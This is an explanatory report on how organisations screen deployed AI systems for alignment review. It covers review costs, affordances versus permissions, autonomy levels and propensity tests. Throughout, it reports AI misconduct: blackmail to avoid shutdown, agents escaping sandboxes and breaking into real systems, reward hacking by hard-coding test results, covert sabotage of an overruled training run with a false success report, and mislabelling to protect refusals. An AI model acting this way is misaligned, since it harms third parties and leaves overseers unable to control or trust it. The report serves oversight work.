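# Screening questions that decide how much alignment scrutiny a deployed AI system needs

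## What does screening decide, and what does it cost to get it wrong?

Screening, in the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), means asking a few quick questions about every AI system to decide which few get alignment scrutiny. Alignment scrutiny is an in-depth examination, through testing, monitoring or a written safety argument, of whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend. A large bank or a government department may run hundreds of AI systems, and a regulator may have to answer for thousands. Nobody has the staff to examine them all in depth. Often the answers to the screening questions place a system in a tier, which determines the duties or tests that follow. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has tiers, and so do many of the scoring questionnaires that organisations fill in for themselves.

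Any quick screening test misclassifies some systems. It may pass a system that needs scrutiny (a miss) or flag a sound one (a false alarm), which can take up weeks of a reviewer's time. Whether the test is worth using depends on how often each error happens and how serious it is.

### Models, systems and agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs, often one that has learned to do so from data. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into an application people can use. One model can be part of many systems. The same model may answer questions about opening hours in a shop's system and approve refunds in another company's. Most screening questions are therefore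 about the system, though developers of the largest models also screen the model itself.

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps with limited human involvement, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's payment software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when agents are unreliable, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. A wrong screening decision therefore matters more for an agent than for other AI systems.

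Not all harm from AI is an alignment failure. Sometimes a person misuses a system that works as designed. Anthropic, for example, has reported that attackers used its AI model Claude for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. Sometimes the system is bad at its job. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine, where it sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money.

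Their example of an alignment failure comes from another Anthropic experiment. Claude worked in a simulated company with a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and read in internal emails that the leadership planned to shut it down. It reasoned that it could not advance the goal while offline, and threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless the company cancelled the shutdown. Claude understood its goal but pursued it in a way that no reasonable user would have wanted.

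In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify harm the developer did not intend as misalignment if the system knows its outputs will cause it, and as a mistake if it does not. They concede that this requires a very broad notion of what it means for an AI system to know something, and some real cases are hard to classify. For example, the vending-machine agent also proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and it is not obvious whether this was a mistake or misalignment. An alignment screen also does not cover every safety risk, since a system that does exactly what its user wants can still be dangerous if the user is a criminal.

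### What a full review involves

The most familiar part is behavioural testing, in which testers put a system in a situation where it could misbehave, perhaps with an incentive to, and watch what it does. Software now does a lot of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once.

Monitoring continues after release, with people or other software reading some of what the system does to look for unauthorised conduct. The share they read can be small. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, urged Anthropic to raise its monitoring of the programming agent Claude Code from 10% to something closer to 100%.

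A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Safety cases are still rare. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called Anthropic's 2025 report on two of its Claude models the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case. The successor to that report, on Claude Opus 4.6, examined eight ways the model might sabotage people's efforts, including copying itself out of the company's control and planting hidden flaws in code. The evidence came from simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use, and outside testing.

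Checking such an argument is slow. METR's review ran from 11 February to 4 March 2026, and the reviewers asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered one section of another report and took from 6 March to 27 April. These dates don't show how many hours the reviewers worked, and reviewing an ordinary customer-service agent would take much less work. Still, given these timelines, 100 hours per system seems like a modest guess for a serious review.

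Computing is often the cheap part. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, about 1,000 runs of one agent cost an estimated 50 to 500 dollars. Software-engineering tests can cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass with one agent set-up at several hundred to over 2,200 dollars. Expertise is harder to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists increasing the supply of auditors without losing quality among the field's most urgent problems. It also warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it and users change their habits. An organisation that reviewed all its systems this year would therefore soon have to review them again.

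### The arithmetic of a screen

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a screen sorts systems. Sensitivity is the share of systems needing scrutiny that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of systems not needing scrutiny that it clears.

Suppose an organisation runs 500 systems, of which 20 would fail a full review. (The numbers are invented.) Screening takes one hour per system and a full review takes 100. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the screen flags 16 of the 20 bad systems and misses the other 4. It also wrongly flags 48 of the 480 sound systems, so 64 systems go to full review. Screening takes 500 hours and the full reviews take 6,400, for a total of 6,900 hours, compared with 50,000 for reviewing every system.

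Three out of four of those reviews will find nothing wrong, mostly because bad systems are rare. People who run such a screen may well mistake this for a sign that it is too strict.

Compared with reviewing everything, screening saves 43,100 hours but misses four bad systems, which is 10,775 hours saved per miss. If the average miss does harm worth more than 10,775 hours of review, the organisation would do better to review everything. Compared with reviewing nothing, screening takes 6,900 hours to find 16 bad systems, or about 431 hours each. If a miss does less harm than that, the organisation would do better to review nothing. At 100 dollars an hour (another invented figure), screening makes sense when a miss costs between roughly 43,000 dollars and 1.1 million dollars. Anthropic's vending-machine agent lost a little over 1,000 dollars when it ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*,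 and harms of that size don't justify a screening programme. An agent that can move customers' savings may belong above the upper limit, where everything gets a review.

Now let sensitivity fall to 50% and change nothing else.

| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems flagged | 64 | 58 |
| Bad systems missed | 4 | 10 |
| Hours spent | 6,900 | 6,300 |
| Reviewing everything is better if a miss costs more than | 10,775 hours | 4,370 hours |
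| Reviewing nothing is better if a miss costs less than | 431 hours | 630 hours |

The worse screen saves 600 hours, but it raises the number of bad systems in use without a review from 4 to 10. A manager who looks only at hours spent will miss that increase.

The upper limit has a general form. Let *R* be the hours for a full review, *k* the hours for a screen, *p* the share of systems that are bad, *s* the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *f* the share of systems that the screen flags. Then the harm per miss at which screening and reviewing everything cost the same is

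H = (R(1 − f) − k) / (p(1 − s)), where f = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

*p* is hard to estimate because an organisation that has not reviewed its systems does not know how many would fail. If 50 of the 500 would fail instead of 20, the limit drops from 10,775 hours to 4,100 with the same screen.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure. A reviewer discovers a false alarm after spending 100 hours and finding nothing, but a miss goes unnoticed until something goes wrong or somebody reviews the systems that the screen cleared. Suppose the organisation picks 50 of its 436 cleared systems at random and gives each a full review, which takes 5,000 hours in total. On average it will find about half a bad system if the sensitivity is 80% and about one if it is 50%, a difference too small to tell the good screen from the poor one.

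Planting faults is a better method. The auditing agent that runs hundreds of parallel conversations found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. This measures the agent's sensitivity only roughly, because with ten cases a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% would fit the result. In a January 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained models to sabotage the company overtly and found that their pre-release audits can catch such a model. Overt sabotage is presumably easier to catch than hidden sabotage. Both results also come from deep testing, so a one-hour questionnaire would need its own trial, with planted cases that the people filling it in do not know about.

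The worked example also counts a system as bad only if a full review would fail it, but full reviews miss problems too. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The true number of misses is therefore higher than the table shows, and nobody can work out how much higher from the screen's own records.

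### Where the sorting comes from

Matching the depth of examination to the possible harm is much older than modern AI. Lawyers call it risk-based regulation, in which legal duties grow with the harm a product could do. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) compare the AI Act's risk levels with an established example, the EU's rules for medical devices. Those rules sort devices into classes by detailed criteria and build on decades of practice under an earlier directive. The AI Act has no such history, and Schnitzer and colleagues find that it leaves more doubt about where a given product belongs.

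Banks have sorted their mathematical models for years. The documents that American regulators withdrew in April 2026 include a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and the main guidance from 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The consultancy Management Solutions notes that the 2011 guidance treated proportionality only in general terms. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is more specific. A bank judges each model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output. The bank might measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio. A material model warrants much more rigorous oversight than an immaterial one, which the bank may only list, monitor for performance,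 and watch for conditions that would make it material.

That last duty on immaterial models is sensible because it treats a screening result as something that can expire. The regulators also recognise that the same model can carry different risks at different banks. But they exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both novel and fast-changing.

Exposure and purpose measure how much depends on a model's output. For a credit model, that is most of what a bank needs to know, because the model only produces a number. A person has to decide to use such a model for a job it wasn't built for, but an agent can take on such a job without anyone deciding that it should. How much harm the agent then does depends on what it can reach and how it goes about its task. Three screening questions cover what exposure and purpose miss. Can the system act outside its design frame,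 meaning the tasks, tools, data and setting for which its developers built and tested it? Could it pursue its goal in ways that nobody intended, as Claude did in the simulated company? Can it acquire resources such as money, computing power or access to other systems?

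## Can the system act outside the frame it was designed for?

Suppose a hotel chain has an agent that answers guests' questions and changes the dates of their bookings. These tasks, and the tools and data they involve, are the agent's design frame. The chain has some idea how the agent behaves within that frame because it has tested the agent there, but it doesn't know what the agent would do with the payroll files, which it never tested.

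"Can the agent open the payroll files?" may be a question about its permissions or its affordances. A permission is an action the operator has authorised the system to take, and the chain never authorised this one. An affordance is an action the system is able to take, whether or not anyone intended it. If the agent logs in through a manager's account that also has access to payroll, it has the affordance without the permission. Someone filling in a form about the agent will probably answer from its permissions, since those are what the chain has on record, but the harm the agent can do depends on its affordances.

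The opposite mismatch, where a system is permitted to do something it can't do, is mostly harmless. An agent with permission to email guests but no mail account just fails at its job. So the screening question is whether the system can do things it isn't permitted to do.

### Test environments that did not hold

In 2026 two leading developers discovered that their own models had such affordances. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken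 into the real systems of three outside organisations. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit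 of a narrow task. For screening, the operational failure alone would have been enough, because the models could do something that everyone responsible for them believed they could not.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes a fourth incident. The original search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, and one of them, from January 2026, contained another break-in. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. So a leading AI company looking specifically for runs with internet access missed some the first time, and a hotel chain filling in a questionnaire is unlikely to do better.

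OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got around the limits set for them during training and security tests. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet, and mostly from one another. From May the agents left each other notes in a shared store of software packages, and they found a way online. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July and resumed testing, but the agents were online again by 8 July. They went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the isolated computer on which each agent ran, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

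An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The model was allowed to use the internet, but that permission covered far more actions than AISI had in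 mind.

The European Commission could also open formal probes of OpenAI and Anthropic over these events as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some of the activity at OpenAI began in training runs. The rest of these events happened in security tests, where the testers had asked the models to break into something and had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards. The events are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent will act outside its frame. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, advising organisations that deploy agents, cautions that two companies' disclosures do not establish an industry pattern, though it no longer considers the risk hypothetical. The incidents are better evidence about operators' mistakes, since an office can misconfigure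 a network as easily as a laboratory can.

### Six affordances, and what would justify a "no"

An operator can break this question down into separate questions about tools, credentials, network access, code execution, memory and other agents. A design document is weak evidence on any of them because it records what somebody intended, so a "no" needs evidence from the running system.

Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as "look up a booking". A tool that only reads a database cannot damage it, and an agent with a few narrow tools can take only a few actions. The exception is a computer use agent, described in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. It scrolls, clicks and types, so it can do anything a person could do at that machine, and a list of its tools cannot justify answering "no" to this section's question. For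 other agents, the evidence for a "no" is the list of functions in the live configuration, each marked read or write, plus a record of somebody attempting forbidden actions and failing. IMDA recommends such attempts in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that determine what the tools can reach. IMDA advises giving an agent its own identity and credentials instead of a borrowed staff account. This controls the access the operator grants, but an agent may also find other credentials. OpenAI's agents, for example, used Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet. Answering "no" therefore requires listing the rights attached to the agent's account and searching everything the agent can read for exposed credentials, which is impossible if the agent can read the open web.

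To show that an agent has no internet access, a tester has to try to connect from inside the agent's own machine and fail. An instruction saying there is no internet is not evidence, as Anthropic found. The tester also has to check every internal service the machine can reach, because one of them may be online. OpenAI's package store had internet access so that it could download software, and the agents used it to reach the rest of the internet.

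An agent that can run code can write tools that are not on the list, which undermines the other answers. "No" is justified if none of the agent's tools can run code, even indirectly, such as through a spreadsheet macro. If one can, the answer depends on the sandbox. OpenAI's experience suggests that, with a very capable model, a sandbox that has passed its tests justifies "not easily" rather than "no".

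Any place where an agent can write something and read it later serves as memory, so switching off the official memory feature may leave other memory in place. OpenAI found that its agents' notes to one another usually began as this kind of informal memory. Evidence that a system has no memory would be a clean start for every task and a check that nothing the agent wrote has survived. IMDA treats memory as a particular concern when the agent also handles sensitive data, because it could carry that data from one session to the next.

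Finally, an agent that cannot delete a file may be able to ask another agent that can. The operator therefore needs the tool list of every agent that this one can call, because it can use their tools through them. If the agents share storage, they could still pass requests through it after the official channel between them is disabled, so answering "no" to this question also requires separate storage.

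### Levels of autonomy, levels of permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work divides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
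| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when the consequences are serious |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can do little beyond an emergency stop |

A hypothetical example is meant to show that the levels do not depend on the technology. An agent with fixed tools is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At level 3, the agent drafts and carries out the research plan, while the user can comment along the way but cannot take over.

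They distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency grows with the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The autonomy levels therefore don't answer the screening question, because this agent may be at level 5 and still be unable to do anything except calculate. An operator can use the level to judge how likely a person is to be watching when something goes wrong, but not to determine what the agent can reach.

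Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, rate each system twice. The capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what an agent is technically able to do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation. The allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, describes what the organisation authorises:

- At A1 the agent does one bounded task when a person calls it.
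- At A2 it gives advice.
- At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way back or some other mitigation.
- At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- At A5 it makes decisions by itself under policies that people wrote beforehand.

Reviewers rate capability first, and the rating caps the allowed level, so a C3 agent can get at most A3. They then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. The acceptable level depends heavily on whether people can reverse the system's actions. A coding agent's changes to a version-controlled program are easy to undo, but commands to a chemical plant are not.

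This is close to the distinction between affordance and permission, but capability in their sense is a property of the agent, not its surroundings. An agent has the same capability on a sealed machine as on an open office network, but very different affordances. An organisation could rate both levels carefully and still not know that the machine was online.

Singapore's framework, now at version 1.5 (May 2026), does look at the surroundings. IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of actions it can take. It then lists factors that raise the impact of a failure:

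- how little error the use case tolerates
- access to sensitive data
- access to external systems
- the scope of the agent's actions (reading or writing, few tools or many)
- how hard those actions are to reverse

Other factors raise the likelihood of failure, including the level of autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, and reliance on an outside supplier. External access appears under both headings because an agent can damage outside systems and attackers can use outside content to mislead the agent. IMDA's instrument is the most useful of the three for screening. Its weakness is its definition of action-space, which covers the tools an agent is allowed to use and the permissions on them, and gives "authority" and "capabilities" as synonyms, so an organisation that follows the definition literally will record permissions.

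In a case study in the framework, Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of IT support ticket on the severity of a mistake, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles about 60% of tickets by itself, including password resets and access requests. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%, which include permission modifications. But granting an access request often means modifying somebody's permissions, and the agent itself reads each ticket and decides which tier it belongs in. If it misfiles one, only limits on its account's rights can prevent it from making a change that the tiers don't permit.

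### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues claim that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. If they are right, an operator could answer much of the screening question by pointing to the autonomy level it chose.

The claim holds up well for simple systems. Zheng and colleagues cap a C1 tool at A1, which would rule out the unsupervised calculator. That seems too strict, and they also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. There is also evidence that design makes a large difference to how a capable model behaves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of security test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds it.

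The claim that designers set an agent's autonomy is harder to defend for highly capable agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it something to measure rather than set. OpenAI's designers had chosen to isolate their agents, but the agents were capable enough to escape. Approval also failed as a safeguard. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then took a "GO" message from another agent, with a six-minute deadline, as authorisation and continued. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the original request, so by their definition the other agent had no standing to approve anything.

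Developers choose how much autonomy to grant a system, but whether it stays within that limit depends on how the limit is enforced, and a more capable system needs stronger enforcement. IMDA advises operators to enforce human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. A screening form should therefore cover what would stop the agent if it tried to exceed its autonomy level, because this is much more informative than the number of the level.

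### Can it, or does it tend to?

Newer models seem less likely to act outside their frames. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely to escape from sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic recreated its own incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to roughly 31–33% with Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

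These figures measure propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The newer models faced the same recreated scenarios, so they had the same opportunities to cause harm but took them less often. If the 31% test rate carried over to real work, an agent that had such an opportunity in 1,000 tasks would still do something severely harmful in about 310 of them.

A low propensity in tests may not carry over to deployment, because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 scored high for test awareness on 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those audits are separate from the sandbox tests and the recreated incidents, so the figure is only grounds for suspicion about those results. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree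 about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Although a low propensity is a good reason to expect a favourable full review, it is a poor reason to skip one, since the evidence for it comes from the kind of testing that a screen is supposed to ration.

### A version an operator can answer

For a quick screen, an operator could ask: *could this system use its tools, accounts and connections to do something that its task does not require and that we could not undo before it caused harm?* The operator can answer this in four steps.

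1. Describe the task in two sentences and list the actions it requires.
2. List every tool, account and connection, and next to each write everything it makes possible, including whatever the prompt tells the system not to do.
3. Cross out the actions that the task requires.
4. Answer "yes" if anything harmful and hard to undo is left. Also answer "yes" if the system can run code, operate a browser or a computer, or call an agent that nobody has screened.

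The hotel's agent needs to read reservations, change dates and write to guests. But the manager's account it borrows also opens the payroll files, and its mail tool can write to any address. It could therefore send salary data out of the company, so the answer is "yes". If the chain gives the agent an account limited to reservations and restricts the mail tool to the guest on the booking, the answer becomes "no". These changes take far less work than a 100-hour review, and they make the agent safer whatever its propensities.

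The rule would have flagged the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because they could all run code. But it also produces many false alarms, since every coding assistant and browser agent gets a "yes". In the earlier example with 500 systems, a drop in specificity from 90% to 50% would send another 192 problem-free systems to full review, which would take 19,200 hours. An organisation that mostly runs such agents will need another question to sort them.

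The rule also depends on a complete list, which even Anthropic did not have at first, and the list goes out of date as soon as somebody adds a tool. The rule fails when the task is vague. If an assistant's job is to help staff with whatever they ask, the operator will cross out nearly everything in step 3, and their most open-ended system may get a "no". The operator should answer "yes" if nobody can define the task in two sentences.

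Checking which tools an agent has will not identify one that does harm with the access its task requires. In Anthropic's simulated company, Claude used only the email access it already had for its work when it threatened to disclose personal information.

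## Could it pursue its goal in ways nobody intended?

The problem in Anthropic's simulated company was how Claude did its job. Failures of this kind usually begin with a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people want. A system that gets very good at raising the proxy may find ways to do so that don't serve the real aim.

### How a coding agent learns to cheat

Suppose a developer is training a model to repair software. In one exercise, the model must fix an online shop's program that charges shipping twice when an order goes out in two parcels. The developer wants the program to calculate the right total for every possible order. Nobody can check every order, so the developer writes three tests, each an order with a known correct total, and uses passing them as the proxy.

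The model makes 100 attempts. In 10 of them it repairs the calculation. In another 5 it leaves the calculation unchanged and adds a few lines that check for the three test orders and return the expected totals. The other 85 fail. All 15 passing attempts earn the same reward, and the training method, reinforcement learning, makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so it reinforces hard-coding the totals as well as repairing the calculation.

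The next bug is harder. In 100 attempts, the model finds the repair only once, but the trick still works five times, so five of the six rewarded attempts are cheats. Training also keeps reinforcing the trick because it is much the same for every bug, while each real repair is different. Months later, a customer asks the finished model to fix a bug it can't solve. The model falls back on the trick, the tests pass, and shoppers keep paying double. Scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture is called reward hacking. A model can do this without having any plan of its own.

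Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested eight recent models for a related shortcut. Developers often build training exercises from bugs that programmers have already fixed, and a carelessly prepared exercise still contains the fix in the project's stored history. Gui took 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, removed the later history and cut off the internet, so that there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one, searching the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and in some runs the whole disk. These attempts were more common on the harder tasks, as the shop example would predict. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, triggered one flag in 20 tasks, for a search the task arguably required.

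Gui believes the models learned this habit in training exercises that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but Gui trained no models, so the evidence about the cause is indirect. Some of the milder searches count as cheating only because this was a test; a company with broken software might welcome an agent that found the official fix. Searching the whole disk is more worrying, because on a programmer's own computer the same commands would reach personal files and credentials.

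Learning to cheat on coding tasks may affect a model's behaviour outside coding. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 about an experimental model trained on real coding exercises. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this.

### Incompetence and the vending machine

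A system can also miss its goal because it is bad at the job. A better model or better tools will usually fix incompetence, but they may make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. The errors offer a rough way to distinguish the two. An incompetent agent errs in all directions, and does so less often when it gets better information, while an agent pursuing something else keeps erring in the same direction even after somebody points out the mistake.

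Anthropic's vending-machine experiments produced errors of both kinds. In the first experiment, described in *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month with instructions to make a profit. In the second, described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, added research tools and a record of what each item had cost, and appointed another agent as chief executive.

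| What the agents did | Reading | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told customers to pay into an account that the agent had made up | Incompetence | It served no goal |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online | Incompetence | It lost an easy profit and pleased nobody |
| Priced metal cubes below cost | Mostly incompetence | The agent quoted prices without research, and pricing improved once it had to check |
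| Kept giving discounts | Borderline | The agent announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days |
| Cut discounts but tripled refunds | Probably unintended pursuit of a goal | Generosity moved from one form to another |
| Agreed to an onion contract that US law forbids | Incompetence | The chief executive cancelled it when a member of staff mentioned the law |

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, the discounts were a way to please customers, a goal that training had rewarded but the shop's owner had not asked for. But the first agent also had trouble with memory and may simply have forgotten its own policy. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret the experiments as showing that the agent failed to do its job and to recognise the limits of what it could do.

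Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation for the refunds. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though a refund gives up the whole price. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Still, nobody compared this agent with one trained without the pressure to please, a comparison that would settle the matter.

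Newer models err in the opposite direction. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiments, also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average and formed a price-fixing cartel when it competed with other agents. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average of $11,182 in a competitive run. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

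Unlike the 2025 shopkeeper, whose incompetence cost its owner money and showed up in the accounts, the simulated agents harmed suppliers, rivals and customers while their accounts looked excellent. An operator who judges an agent by its profits will catch incompetence but reward this kind of harm.

### Experiments on propensity

The threat in Anthropic's simulated company came from a 2025 study of agentic misalignment that put models from many developers in similar dilemmas. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in this test.

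That improvement means more for some models than for others, because Anthropic trained them differently. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the work, reports that the company trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic did not train those models on such scenarios, so their perfect scores are better evidence of improvement. In smaller experiments, training on conversations in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical dilemma worked better than training on scenarios like the test. The researchers think these conversations teach the model the reasons for an answer as well as the answer itself.

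*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures in which an auditing agent played out each scenario 20 times per model and another model classified the results. In one scenario, the agent under test works on an AI company's research project. It has objected to a training run that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials, 11 times covertly. In one case it replaced a crucial file with zeros, so the training had no effect, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

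Among the other models, Kimi K2.6 committed covert sabotage once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. But they often blocked or changed the run without permission and told the team, at rates from 2 in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6. An operator would much rather have an agent that discloses what it did than one that hides it, but both have exceeded their instructions.

A simpler experiment from the same researchers gives stronger evidence about causes. They asked models to label whether another AI system had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the system had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When told that the "compliant" label would have that effect instead, it gave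 the wrong label in 16.7%. For Opus 4.8 the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated effect of the labels must have influenced the models' answers.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a valid label. Models from other developers gave wrong labels much less often. However, the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose models are more reliable in general.

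*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents give way to gradual pressure, using 157 scripted sequences of office requests. A simulated user might ask an agent to summarise a company's rules for releasing AI models, then update a harmless figure in them, and finally remove the requirement for human approval. The agent can only list, read and write files, and it fails if the file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers defined in advance.

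Across nine models, agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. In scenarios about losing control of AI systems, such as the one with the approval rule, the average rate was 93.3%. These rates are alarming, but they mostly measure what Lynch and colleagues would call harmful compliance, rather than an agent pursuing its goal in ways nobody intended. The agent does what its user asks, and the problem is the user's intent.

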